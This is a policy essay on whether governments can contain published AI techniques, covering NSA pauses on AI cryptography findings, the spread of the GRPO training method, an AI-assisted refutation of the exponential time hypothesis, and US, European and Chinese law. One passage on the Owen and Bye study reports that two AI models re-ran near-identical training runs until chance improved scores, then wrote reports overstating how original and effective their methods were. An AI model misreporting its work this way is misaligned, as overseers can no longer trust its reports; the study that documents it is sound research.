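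Two days earlier, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) had argued against slowing the research. Shafi Goldwasser is a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, and she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She favours caution in disclosing a discovery that threatens systems in use, because people need time to respond. But she opposes slowing discovery itself, because cryptographers come to trust a system when many people have tried and failed to break it. She also argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories, so a pause would not stop adversaries from making them.

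The joint statement cites her on that last point and adds that "American labs are not the only research labs". This is about as close as the two companies came to publicly disagreeing with the NSA.

Goldwasser's argument is strongest if other countries can find the weaknesses themselves. If they would have to steal them, a pause has an advantage over secrecy, because an attack that hasn't been developed can't be stolen. The NSA might reasonably want to wait until the laboratories have better security. But one of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

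Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects the proposed rules to fail because foreign companies would carry on with research that Americans could not do. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. The rules could also drive away the foreign experts that American laboratories rely on. One source said that some of them might lose the right to read their own work if it were classified.

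Clearances would be the strictest American limit on cryptography since the export controls of the 1990s, which did not stop the ideas from spreading. The first look resembles the review that cryptographers accepted in 1980, except that the 1980 review was voluntary.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it both breaks and protects codes. If it got a first look, it could learn of a new attack before the people at risk did and use it secretly. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, written for a Washington think tank, writes that the agency secretly influenced an American standard for generating cryptographic keys. The standards institute withdrew the algorithm after documents leaked in 2013 exposed the agency's efforts. Castro also notes that an outside researcher, Matt Blaze, found a serious flaw in the government's Clipper system. In 2026,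 though, the NSA did warn the public, and Axios reported that it did so sooner than the companies had expected.

### How long the secret can last

Neither episode tested whether a government can contain a technique after publication. The public could use Fable 5 only as a service, and its weights had never left the control of Anthropic and its partners. Some researchers and officials knew the code-breaking methods. In both cases the government could identify the people who had what it wanted to restrict, and those people had good reasons to cooperate. If a laboratory had posted a code-breaking method online, the NSA would not have known which readers to approach.

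Two discoveries within months of each other suggest that the secret won't last long, even without a publication. The companies have not said whether they found the same weakness. If they did, a third laboratory with a similar model can probably find it too. If they found different ones, such models can find several weaknesses in older cryptography, and keeping any one of them secret protects less.

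If each laboratory had an independent one-in-ten chance of finding something this year, both would succeed only one time in a hundred. Both did succeed, which suggests the chances were higher. The two companies were not fully independent, because they train similar models on much the same mathematics. Chinese researchers can read the same mathematics, but they may lack a strong enough model and the computing power to run it for long enough.

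The companies have not given dates, so it is impossible to calculate how far apart the discoveries were, and rivals have one less clue about how capable a model needs to be. But rivals now know that AI can find a weakness in the older mathematics, and Prince's remark points them to RSA and elliptic curves. Officials could hardly have avoided revealing some of this, because organisations will not replace their encryption quickly without a reason. The American biosecurity board faced the same problem when it wanted to warn the world about bird flu without explaining how to make it spread.

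To be useful, the secret must last until people have replaced the weak systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027, and the deadline for federal agencies is 2030. If Anthropic had its finding by October and a Chinese laboratory really is 90 days behind, others could have it by about January. That estimate is crude because a general gap in ability is a poor guide to how long one difficult problem will take. A rival might take much longer or might steal the answer. New encryption also will not protect messages that adversaries have already recorded, so for those the secret has to last as long as their contents matter.

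## How fast a simple AI technique spreads once published

DeepSeek published group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a way of training language models, in February 2024. No government is known to have tried to suppress it, so its history shows how a useful AI technique spreads without opposition. DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 in January 2025. By the end of that month, a Berkeley researcher had posted a small imitation online that anyone could run for less than $30.

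### How GRPO works

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presented GRPO as a more efficient form of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers instead of giving it examples to copy. The usual method was proximal policy optimization (PPO), published in 2017. PPO scores an answer by whether it did better or worse than expected, and it needs a second neural network to estimate the expected result. That network is typically about as large as the model itself, so it uses a lot of memory and computing power.

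GRPO does without the second network. The model answers the same question several times, a grader scores the answers, and the group's average score becomes the expectation. Training then makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely. The size of the push depends on a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a model tries a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one of the eight were right, its advantage would be about +2.65, since GRPO gives a rare success a larger advantage than a common one. If all eight were right or all were wrong, every reward would equal the mean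 and the model would learn nothing from the comparison.

GRPO also limits how much credit a single change to the model can receive. For example, if the limit is 20 per cent and the model gave the next word of a right answer a probability of 10 per cent, raising that to 12 per cent adds credit, but raising it further adds no more. A separate penalty discourages the model from moving too far from an earlier copy of itself.

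The paper describes the whole procedure in about a dozen lines and gives the main settings, such as 64 answers per question. An engineer who already knew PPO could understand it in one sitting.

The formula was only a small part of what made DeepSeek's model good at mathematics, though. The team started with a model that solved 12.5 per cent of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. Further training, mostly on mathematical text and code, raised the score to 36.2 per cent, and training on worked solutions raised it to 46.8 per cent. GRPO added the last five points, bringing the score to 51.7 per cent. To get the mathematical text, the team had sifted billions of web pages and kept 35.5 million. The paper explains how, but repeating that work takes much longer than programming the formula.

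### From a paper to a standard tool

GRPO seems to have attracted much more attention after R1 appeared than in the eleven months before. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes its popularity to its efficiency and to R1's success. A government would have had its best chance of containing GRPO in those eleven months, but it would have had to recognize the method's importance from a paper about a small mathematics model. The NSA failed at a similar task in the 1970s, when it let through the grant proposal that supported RSA.

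DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and other people began reproducing its methods within days. Jiayi Pan, a Berkeley researcher, imitated R1-Zero, a related model that DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked solutions. Pan's project, *TinyZero*, applied this method to multiplication and countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model with 3 billion parameters learned to search for solutions and check its own work. By 30 January someone had saved a copy of the *TinyZero* instructions on a German institute's server.

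The $30 covered only the final stage of training. Pan started from a Qwen model, which the Chinese company Alibaba had paid to train and released for free, and used veRL, a free software library for reinforcement learning. Training a model that reasons as well as R1 on many subjects takes far more computing power. But Pan showed that a researcher with a tiny budget could reproduce and study the effect.

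A newsletter item on *TinyZero* reports that PPO and another method, PRIME, gave similar results to GRPO. If that holds beyond *TinyZero*'s puzzles, suppressing GRPO would have achieved little even before R1 appeared, because PPO had been public since 2017. GRPO reduced the compute needed for training, but training a model by trial and error on problems with checkable answers may have been the more important idea.

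Also in January 2025, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started a larger reproduction called Open-R1. The company added a ready-made GRPO trainer to its widely used TRL library, so a programmer can use GRPO without having read the paper.

Textbook-style explanations and new versions soon followed. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) described the method in a survey from March. In July, Alibaba's Qwen team published *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), which limits changes at the level of the whole answer instead of each word. *Reasoning Curriculum*, from October, uses a variant called DAPO that discards any question on which the answers are all right or all wrong. DAPO also drops the penalty for drifting, but it keeps the formula for the advantage that DeepSeek published in 2024.

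In February 2026, *Beyond KL Divergence* (2026) cited at least six papers that modified or re-examined GRPO. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026), from November, still cites the DeepSeek paper, as well as newer methods that arrange the answers into groups within groups. An official trying to ban GRPO by then would have had to decide how different a variant must be to escape the ban. A narrow definition would miss most newer versions, and a broad one might cover much of the reinforcement learning that AI companies do.

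### Where the copies are

Removing GRPO from circulation would now take the cooperation of many people who have no connection with DeepSeek.

| Where GRPO is written down | Who could remove it |
|---|---|
| The original paper | DeepSeek and the sites that host it, but not the readers' downloads |
| Software libraries such as veRL and TRL | The maintainers, but only from future versions |
| Later papers that reprint the formula | Authors and publishers in many countries |
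| Private copies and saved web pages | Each owner, if anyone can find them |
| Language models that learned it from these texts | The developer, if it still controls the weights |

Current language models can explain GRPO to a beginner and write a program that carries it out. No comparable help was available in the historical cases. A company that runs its model as a service could try to make it refuse such requests, but once a model's weights are public, anyone who has a copy can keep using it for this purpose.

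Details of a published method can end up in new AI models within months. In January 2026, researchers published Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which trains a model on its own earlier mistakes. By October, Owen and Bye had found signs that two new models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had memorised details of the method (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). The SDPO paper was probably in their training data, so nobody had to teach them the method deliberately.

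### A proof that others simplified within days

A mathematical idea can spread even faster than a training method, because a reader can check a proof without training anything. The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n switches and a list of conditions, each involving three of them. A condition might require at least one of three things, such as that switch 1 is on, switch 5 is off, or switch 9 is on. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies every condition.

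Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, so each extra switch doubles the work. Cleverer methods do better, but the hypothesis was that for large puzzles, every method's work must grow by at least some fixed percentage, on average, for each extra switch.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a proof that the hypothesis is false. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains OpenAI's result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the algorithm takes 2 to the power of n × log log n ÷ √(log n) steps. That exponent grows more slowly than n, so the percentage of extra work each added switch requires falls towards zero as the puzzle gets larger.

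By 28 October, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs, giving up some of the algorithm's speed to make the argument easier to follow. Fortnow recommended O'Donnell's version to anyone who wanted to understand it. On 21 November, Siggy, a blogger with a physics doctorate, outlined the argument for general readers in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026). A week later, Cook reported an even simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

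Simplification used to take much longer. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours in 1985 checking every step of a new proof and still being unable to explain the idea behind it. He didn't really understand it until years later, when he and a colleague wrote another proof. He points out that a reader who gets stuck can now ask an AI for help. A badly written paper therefore does less to slow the spread of a technique than it once did, even if only its authors understand it at first.

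Anthropic's algorithm is a limited guide to how fast AI techniques spread. It beats trying every setting only when the number of switches in the puzzle has more than 10,000 digits, according to *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026). No computer could store a puzzle that large. People could learn the idea at once partly because they didn't need to make it work on a real machine.

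Voss dates the core discovery to 16 October, ten days before the announcements. During those ten days the US government could perhaps have asked both companies to keep quiet, as they did about their separate cryptography findings. Stopping only one company would have been useless. After 26 October, it would have been too late to ask either, because other people already had the proofs and were improving them.

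### Whether AI can invent a method it has not seen

OpenAI and Anthropic were working on a precise question that had been famous for 27 years. A researcher looking for a better training method has no precise question to answer, and may not know whether a better method exists. Owen and Bye, of the research group Epoch AI, tested how well AI could find a better method without help. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing training method to beat. Neither model had seen SDPO, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

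Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar running times and excluded gains from outside the task, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even that gain seemed to come from older methods that Sol had already learned. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, then wrote reports that made their methods sound more original and effective than they were.

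This is evidence that a laboratory with an unpublished method might keep its lead for a while, at least against a rival that relies on AI models like these. The evidence covers only one method and two models, and Owen and Bye say that progress has been exceptionally fast. The rival may also employ good human researchers, like the people who invented SDPO.

The models' failure to invent SDPO is weak evidence about whether a method can be contained after publication, when rivals can read the paper. Owen and Bye also tested whether models could rebuild SDPO, and those results are more encouraging for containment. GPT-6 Astra, which seemed to remember SDPO, got the highest score by rebuilding part of it but still fell short of the original result. Fable 5.1 gave up trying to rebuild it after several experiments went badly. In a separate test, Fable 5 was given the text of the paper and also failed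 to match the published score.

AI agents are much better at reproducing published research when they have the original code. According to *AI R&D Automation*, the best result on CORE-Bench, which tests this ability, rose from 21.5 per cent in September 2024 to 95.5 per cent in December 2025. CORE-Bench gives agents the researchers' code, so they have to install the software, run it and interpret the output, but they don't have to turn a description into a working method.

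Publishing a paper but withholding the code may slow some imitators. How much depends on what else is available. TinyZero appeared within days because Pan could adapt a free library and a free model. A method that needs entirely new software would probably take longer to copy, but only until someone writes and shares that software.

### Know-how that nobody wrote down

In a 1995 article on nuclear weapons, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued more broadly for the importance of knowledge that is missing from documents. Weapons designers told them in interviews that they relied on judgement acquired through years of designing and testing. Written instructions could not fully replace that experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if designers stopped practising and retired without training successors, some of the knowledge would disappear, and a country that wanted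 new weapons would have to reinvent part of the craft even if it still had all the documents.

Training AI models also takes judgement. Engineers have to choose suitable problems, write a grader that the model can't exploit, and notice when a run is going wrong. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) examines training failures that occur when people use GRPO to teach models to search for information. A newcomer who knows only the formula might waste weeks on such a failure, or conclude that the method doesn't work, as Fable 5.1 seems to have done with SDPO.

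But this know-how is much harder to lose than a weapons designer's. Few people have designed a nuclear weapon, most of them worked in secret, and a full test means setting off a bomb. Thousands of people can experiment with GRPO on small models, and many publish their mistakes. Pan put the complete log of the TinyZero experiments online. The DAPO paper describes changes that improved stability, which other researchers could use without repeating the failures that had led to them.

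Less of what companies learn from the largest training runs becomes public, because few can afford such runs and those that can have commercial reasons to keep quiet. A rival with the GRPO paper and thousands of chips might still need months to learn how to keep a run stable across all of them. It could shorten that time by hiring someone who has already done it.

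## Which laws could reach a published AI technique

Suppose an American researcher posted a new training method online last week. The method is two pages long with forty lines of code, and anyone who rents a few GPUs can use it to train a model that guides beginners through making a dangerous virus. Thousands of people have downloaded it, and sites in Germany, India and Singapore host copies. Most of the laws that US officials might use to contain it would bind the researcher, fewer would bind an American website that hosts a copy, and hardly any would bind a reader in India.

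### Patent secrecy orders

A secrecy order would require a patent application, which the researcher may never file and the patent office might reject. In *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court held that carrying out an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable, so a training formula may not qualify.

If the researcher had applied for a patent, a secrecy order could forbid them to discuss the application and keep it off the public record. The paper would stay online, but the order would matter if the application described improvements missing from the paper. Export rules treat the contents of published patents as public unless a secrecy order covers them, according to Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview*.

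### A secrecy law for AI research

Congress could avoid the need for a patent application by passing a law like the Atomic Energy Act, under which information can be secret no matter who produces it. Mark and Scher find no existing statute that lets officials classify private AI research. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a matter of major economic or political importance. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, so a court would very likely apply the doctrine if an agency claimed this power.

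A new law would also take time to put into effect. Major federal rules ordinarily require up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment and up to 90 more days of review, which can take seven or eight months in total. Alibaba published a variant of GRPO within six months of R1's release. Mark and Scher want Congress to use its power to exempt an AI agency from these steps.

Such a law could bind everyone in the United States, including someone who thought of the method independently. Officials could seek injunctions and prosecute people who passed the method on. They could not prosecute the researcher for posting it before the law passed, because the Constitution forbids punishing an act that was legal at the time. They would also have to define the secret precisely enough for people to know what they may not publish, and a definition that narrow would miss many variants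 of the method, as a definition of GRPO would.

Mark and Scher consider classifying research a sound policy, but they acknowledge two practical weaknesses. AI research can begin on a personal computer, whereas nuclear engineers still need materials that the public cannot buy. Secrecy is also hard to enforce online, even when the government controls who sees a document. In 2023, Top Secret American assessments of the war in Ukraine circulated in chat rooms on Discord, a messaging service.

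### Whether the method is protected speech

Any of these restrictions could face a First Amendment challenge. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect algorithms but not weights. They seem right about algorithms in this example, since a two-page paper explaining a method is about as clear a case of scientific speech as a court is likely to see. Their prediction about weights is less certain. They compare weights to object code, the compiled form of a program, and rely on the *Bernstein* opinion for the view that object code is unprotected. But that opinion left the question open, and it no longer binds any court.

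Mark and Scher also distinguish two kinds of prior restraint: licensing systems and outright bans on publishing, which they call classic prior restraints. Courts can uphold a licensing system if it has the safeguards that the encryption rules in *Bernstein* lacked and if the government must justify each refusal. They think licensing the release of AI models could meet those conditions. Classifying research would be a classic prior restraint.

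In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist organisations, without requiring proof that those organisations were about to attack the United States. That precedent could support a law against coaching a terrorist group in a new AI technique. It gives much less support to a ban on posting the technique publicly, because the Court stressed that the statute left people free to speak independently of such groups.

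### The harm standard after publication

To justify a classic prior restraint, the government would probably have to meet Justice Stewart's test from the Pentagon Papers case, which requires that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. The damage from an engineered epidemic would be irreparable, but it would be harder to show that it was direct or immediate, because someone would first have to train a model, and someone else would have to follow its advice, get the materials and succeed in the laboratory.

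Mark and Scher expect courts to demand hard evidence of danger. Officials would be better placed in one respect than they were with the hydrogen bomb, because they could run the method themselves and show a judge what the resulting model can do. They would have to do this in private, since a public demonstration would confirm that the method works, as the government's affidavits confirmed Howard Morland's article.

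After a method had been online for a week, even good evidence of danger would not be enough to justify a court order. The judge could count only the harm an order could still prevent, which is harm from people who would have found the method on the banned site and nowhere else. Nobody could say that such people would "surely" include an attacker, because a group serious enough to build a biological weapon would also look for a copy on another site.

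A judge might still grant a temporary order for a few days while both sides gathered evidence, as judges did in the Pentagon Papers and hydrogen bomb cases. The order would probably make the researcher take down their own copy. To extend it, the government would have to explain why the order was worth having while the other copies stayed online.

### Export control and the published exclusion

Export control is the tool that the US government used most readily against AI in 2026, but a published technique normally falls outside it. The published exclusion is in section 734.7 of the Commerce Department's regulations, and eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* gives the text in force in August 2026. Unclassified technology or software is outside the export rules once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Someone can make it available through:

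- subscriptions open to anyone
- public libraries
- open conferences
- unlimited distribution in any form, including on a public website
- submission to journals, researchers or conference organisers, if the author intends the material to become public once accepted

The researcher's method therefore stopped being subject to export controls as soon as it appeared on an open website. If the researcher had sent it to a journal first, it was probably exempt from then on, because the last item covers foreign editors and reviewers and mentions formulas and algorithms. European rules did not protect Ron Fouchier as clearly when he sent his bird flu paper to *Science*.

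Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that these exclusions exist because controlling widely available information would be futile and would restrict research and public debate. But the Commerce Department has made exceptions to them for some encryption software and for gun-making files that are ready to load into a machine. It could quickly add another for the new training method because Congress exempted export rules from the usual notice and comment procedures.

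Both existing exceptions mainly cover files that a machine can use. If the department followed that pattern, it would control the forty lines of code but leave the two-page explanation uncontrolled, and anyone could ask a language model to turn the explanation back into code. Controlling the explanation too would mean licensing scientific speech, which would raise the constitutional problems exposed in *Bernstein*.

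American export law formally applies to American technology even when it is abroad, so the operator of a German mirror might also need a licence. But the US government would have little means of making the operator apply for one.

An exception would also fit badly with the statute behind the rules. Before controlling an emerging technology, officials must consider whether other countries are developing it, how a control would affect American development, and whether the control would limit the technology's spread. The new method has already spread abroad, so officials would struggle to justify a control on the first and third points. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, compares such cases to ammonium nitrate, which is made in factories all over the world and used in both fertiliser and homemade bombs. Cremean considers export control of open-source models impossible, and points out that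 a few lines of training code can contain a major improvement.

Language models make the exclusion for published information harder to apply. If someone in Singapore asks an American model to explain the method, the answer repeats public information. If the model works out an unpublished improvement, the exclusion may not apply, because a reply to one user is not a publication. Just Security argues that the company running the model would then be the exporter. That would matter only if an existing control covered the improvement. Model output can already fall under such controls when it concerns weapons. The Law Reform Institute tested public models from four American developers, and every model gave information that would probably count as controlled military data in at least one category.

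### Open weights in the AI Diffusion Rule

The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule is the clearest example of how the Commerce Department treats published AI. In the rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended its export controls on AI chips and added a control on the weights of advanced AI models. The bureau worried that such models could help people without expert training develop weapons of mass destruction.

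The new control covered only closed weights, which a company keeps to itself, for models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Open weights, which anyone can download, were exempt. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the threshold could also rise, because the rule did not cover any model that took fewer operations to train than the most advanced published one. If a company had a closed model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations and someone else published a model that took 3 × 10²⁶, the company's weights would fall outside the control.

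This was a sensible way to avoid guarding abilities that anyone could already download. But the threshold was based on computing power, so if the researcher's method cut the computing power a model needs by a factor of ten, a developer could match a model at the 10²⁶ threshold with only 10²⁵ operations.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the department had not completed the rescission, although people often describe the rule as rescinded. The law firm Pillsbury advised companies that the rule was therefore still in force and that ignoring it carried some risk.

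The government has shown little interest in restricting open weights since then. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for reviewing AI models but did not publish it. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported that the framework apparently leaves out open-weight models.

### Emergency economic powers

The President could declare an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis of most American sanctions. The Act lets the government freeze property in which a foreigner has an interest and forbid Americans from dealing with named foreign people or companies. The President could sanction the operator of the Singapore mirror, for example, and American companies would have to stop selling it web hosting.

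Banning the method itself would be much harder. In 1988 Congress barred the President from using the Act to restrict trade in "informational materials", such as books and films, and in 1994 it extended the exemption to any format or means of transmission. A paper on a foreign website seems to fall well within the exemption. Some material controlled under export law is not exempt, but that exception does not help the government much if the method is already outside export control.

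Courts have enforced the exemption. In 2020, two federal courts blocked President Trump's attempt to use the Act against the video app TikTok, partly because its users share informational materials. In 2024, Congress passed a separate law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025. Congress can therefore go further than the President can alone. However, the Court accepted the law as a response to data collection by a foreign adversary, and the law did not suppress any particular information.

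#### Tornado Cash

The government came closest to sanctioning published code in the case of Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency from many users so that outsiders can't easily trace it. It runs on smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, a record that thousands of computers share. In 2020 its developers gave up the ability to change or delete the main contracts. The Treasury Department sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, saying North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money.

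GitHub, the largest website for sharing source code, took down the project's code and suspended its developers' accounts. A month later the Treasury said that Americans could still copy, post, teach and print the code. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, put a copy back on GitHub for teaching and research. The sanctions therefore affected the code most before officials explained what the rules covered, when companies were guessing cautiously.

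Six users sued, and in November 2024 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The Act covers property, and the court held that the unchangeable contracts were not property because nobody could own them or keep anyone else from using them. The contracts kept running throughout the sanctions, which the Treasury lifted in March 2025.

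The court's reasoning about ownership applies even more clearly to a published technique, which nobody can switch off or keep for themselves. But the court did not decide whether the sanctions violated the First Amendment, and under its ruling ordinary companies and websites can still be sanctioned.

The Defense Production Act is a weaker alternative. President Biden relied on it in a 2023 order that required AI developers to report on powerful models. Mark and Scher argue that Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defence, so it is poorly suited to withholding something. Officials might use it to require reports of large training runs, but probably not to remove a paper.

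### Takedown orders to websites

American officials have no general power to order a website to remove lawful material. They would need a statute that made the method illegal to post, or a court order against the website. Copyright owners can demand the removal of copies, so the researcher could help by asking websites to take down the original paper and code. But AI researchers often publish under licences that let anyone copy their work, and they usually cannot withdraw those rights from people who already have a copy. A rewritten version of the method would not infringe anyone's copyright.

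Officials can ask a company to remove a technique it hosts. A large American host might well agree to remove instructions connected with a biological weapon, and its terms of service probably allow it to. But in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce a private company into suppressing someone else's speech. A request backed by implied threats to the company's licences or contracts could therefore lose in court.

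Voluntary removal would probably do more to contain the method in the first hours than any formal order, because it needs no judge and a few large websites host much of the world's AI code. After a week, removal would mostly make the method harder to find by chance.

### Punishing people who repost it

The government could leave the paper alone and prosecute people who spread it, but a series of Supreme Court decisions protects the publication of truthful, lawfully obtained information. In *Smith v. Daily Mail* (1979), two West Virginia newspapers had printed the name of a 14-year-old accused of murder, which reporters learned by asking witnesses, the police and a prosecutor. The Court held that a state may not punish the publication of truthful, lawfully obtained information about a matter of public significance unless it needs to protect an interest "of the highest order".

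Preventing an epidemic would surely be such an interest, but it would be harder to show that punishment was necessary to protect it. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), a newspaper printed a rape victim's name from a police report left in a press room. The Court ruled for the newspaper, reasoning that punishing people for repeating public information is unlikely to protect anyone. Thousands of people could make the same argument about repeating the published training method.

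The protection can apply even if someone obtained the information illegally. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), a radio host played an illegally recorded phone call between two union officials. He had not taken part in the recording, and the Court held by six votes to three that the state could not punish him for the broadcast. If an employee stole the training method from an AI company and posted it, the employee could be prosecuted, but many of the people who reposted it might not be. But the Court left open whether the same rule protects someone who publishes a trade secret.

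A narrower criminal law would have a better chance. Since 1999 it has been a federal crime to teach or distribute information on how to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction, intending that somebody use it in a violent crime. It is also a crime to give such information to a particular person while knowing that they plan to use it that way. Congress could extend this law to AI training methods that serve the same purpose. The extended law would reach someone who sent the paper to a terrorist with advice on how to use it, even if the paper was public. It would not reach an academic who reposted the paper to criticise it, or someone who reposted it out of a belief in open science.

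### The position in Britain and the European Union

European governments can act against publications more easily than the American government, but they lose most of their power once a secret is public. Peter Wright, a former officer of the British security service MI5, wrote a memoir called *Spycatcher*. In 1986 the British government obtained injunctions that stopped two newspapers from reporting its contents. The book went on sale in the United States in July 1987, and British travellers brought copies home, but the courts kept the injunctions for more than another year. In 1991 the European Court of Human Rights held that the injunctions had been justified until the end of July 1987, but violated freedom of expression after that because the contents were no longer secret.

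The same court went further in *Vereniging Weekblad Bluf! v. the Netherlands* (1995). The Dutch police had seized an issue of a magazine containing a secret service report. The staff reprinted about 2,500 copies overnight and sold them in Amsterdam the next day. The court held that withdrawing the magazine from circulation was no longer necessary once so many people could read the report. If 2,500 copies in one city were enough to make withdrawal unnecessary, a file with mirrors in three countries should be too. But a court might treat instructions for mass murder as more serious than a six-year-old report on political groups.

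Export law in most of these countries follows lists agreed under the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate their export controls. The lists generally exempt basic research and information in the public domain. Even without those exemptions, a control on technology applies only if the information is "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled performance. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) writes that basic machine-learning algorithms would rarely meet that test because they have so many other uses. Governments can also control unlisted technology that is going to a weapons programme, but they first need to know who is sending it and where.

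Britain's Export Control Act 2002 specifically protects communicating information that is already generally available to the public. Ministers may restrict such communication only to the extent necessary. A court could hardly find it necessary to control one copy of a paper while the rest stayed online.

The European Union has one stronger takedown power, a 2021 regulation that lets national authorities order a website anywhere in the Union to remove terrorist content within an hour. Such content includes instructions for making weapons for terrorist purposes. The regulation exempts material published for research, education or journalism, so a scientific paper would probably be exempt. A terrorist group's step-by-step version might not be, and the German mirror could receive an order to remove it the same afternoon.

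### China's draft controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft covers companies that deploy a restricted model overseas, but not foreigners who access one through a website or an app. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and would simplify licensing for exporters of open-source technology. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* explains that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

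The exemption is striking because Chinese authorities have broad powers that American officials lack. China's Cybersecurity Law lets them order websites to delete forbidden information and have foreign sources of it blocked. Within days, they could probably make the training method hard to find inside China for anyone without software to get around the blocks. Yet the drafters did not try to restrict public technology through export law. They may have thought it impossible or wanted foreigners to keep using Chinese open models. To keep a technique at home, officials in Beijing would have to act before publication, when they have a good deal of influence over a Chinese laboratory.

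### The case for a narrow exception

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Nicholas Caputo of the University of Oxford argues that controls on algorithmic ideas would rarely last or do more good than harm. Officials would struggle to tell in advance which ideas mattered. Requiring researchers to register every possible breakthrough would burden a lot of harmless work and give officials a power they could easily abuse. Caputo accepts that secrecy might be necessary in "some extremely narrow and dangerous domains", and cites nuclear secrecy as evidence that governments can sometimes restrict information.

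The best candidate would be a method that is dangerous now but will soon be harmless, such as a way of breaking encryption that banks still use. Like the troopship's sailing date in *Near*, the method would need to stay secret only for a limited time, in this case until the banks had replaced the encryption. A judge could set an end date, and the government could show that one complete description of the method would let an attacker act almost at once. The training method in the example has no date after which it would be harmless.

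A law for such emergencies could require the government to test the method first and show the results to a judge within a day or two. The order could cover only complete working instructions, so that people could still discuss the danger. It could also expire after a few weeks unless the government proved that few copies were in circulation. Caputo also mentions patent buyouts, in which a government buys the rights to an invention from its inventor. A similar payment might persuade a researcher to keep quiet, but it wouldn't affect copies that other people already had.

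Even this law would depend on speed. In the first hour, the paper might be on only one server, and a phone call to the host could get it removed while a judge read the evidence. A week later, the judge could still stop the researcher from publishing the next improvement, but could no longer expect an order to keep the original method from anyone looking for it.

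## Controlling what the technique needs: chips, people and follow-up work

A government that cannot withdraw a published method can still make it hard to use. Building a hydrogen bomb requires an industrial base, and the nearest equivalent for AI is compute. If a technique is only useful on thousands of advanced chips, whoever controls the chips decides who can use it, even among people who read about it on a foreign mirror site that no court could shut down.

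*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argued for treating compute as a point of control, partly because leading laboratories spend a large share of their money on it. Chips are also easy to trace. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China is building its own supply chain, but most large buyers still depend on a few suppliers.

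Because a finished model can run on a few GPUs, chip controls have to stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it.

### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

Suppose a government requires a licence for training runs above 10²⁵ operations, because a dangerous model needs that many today. If better methods divide the number of operations needed by three each year, after three years the same model needs 10²⁵ ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²³. Anyone could train it without a licence unless the government had lowered the threshold.

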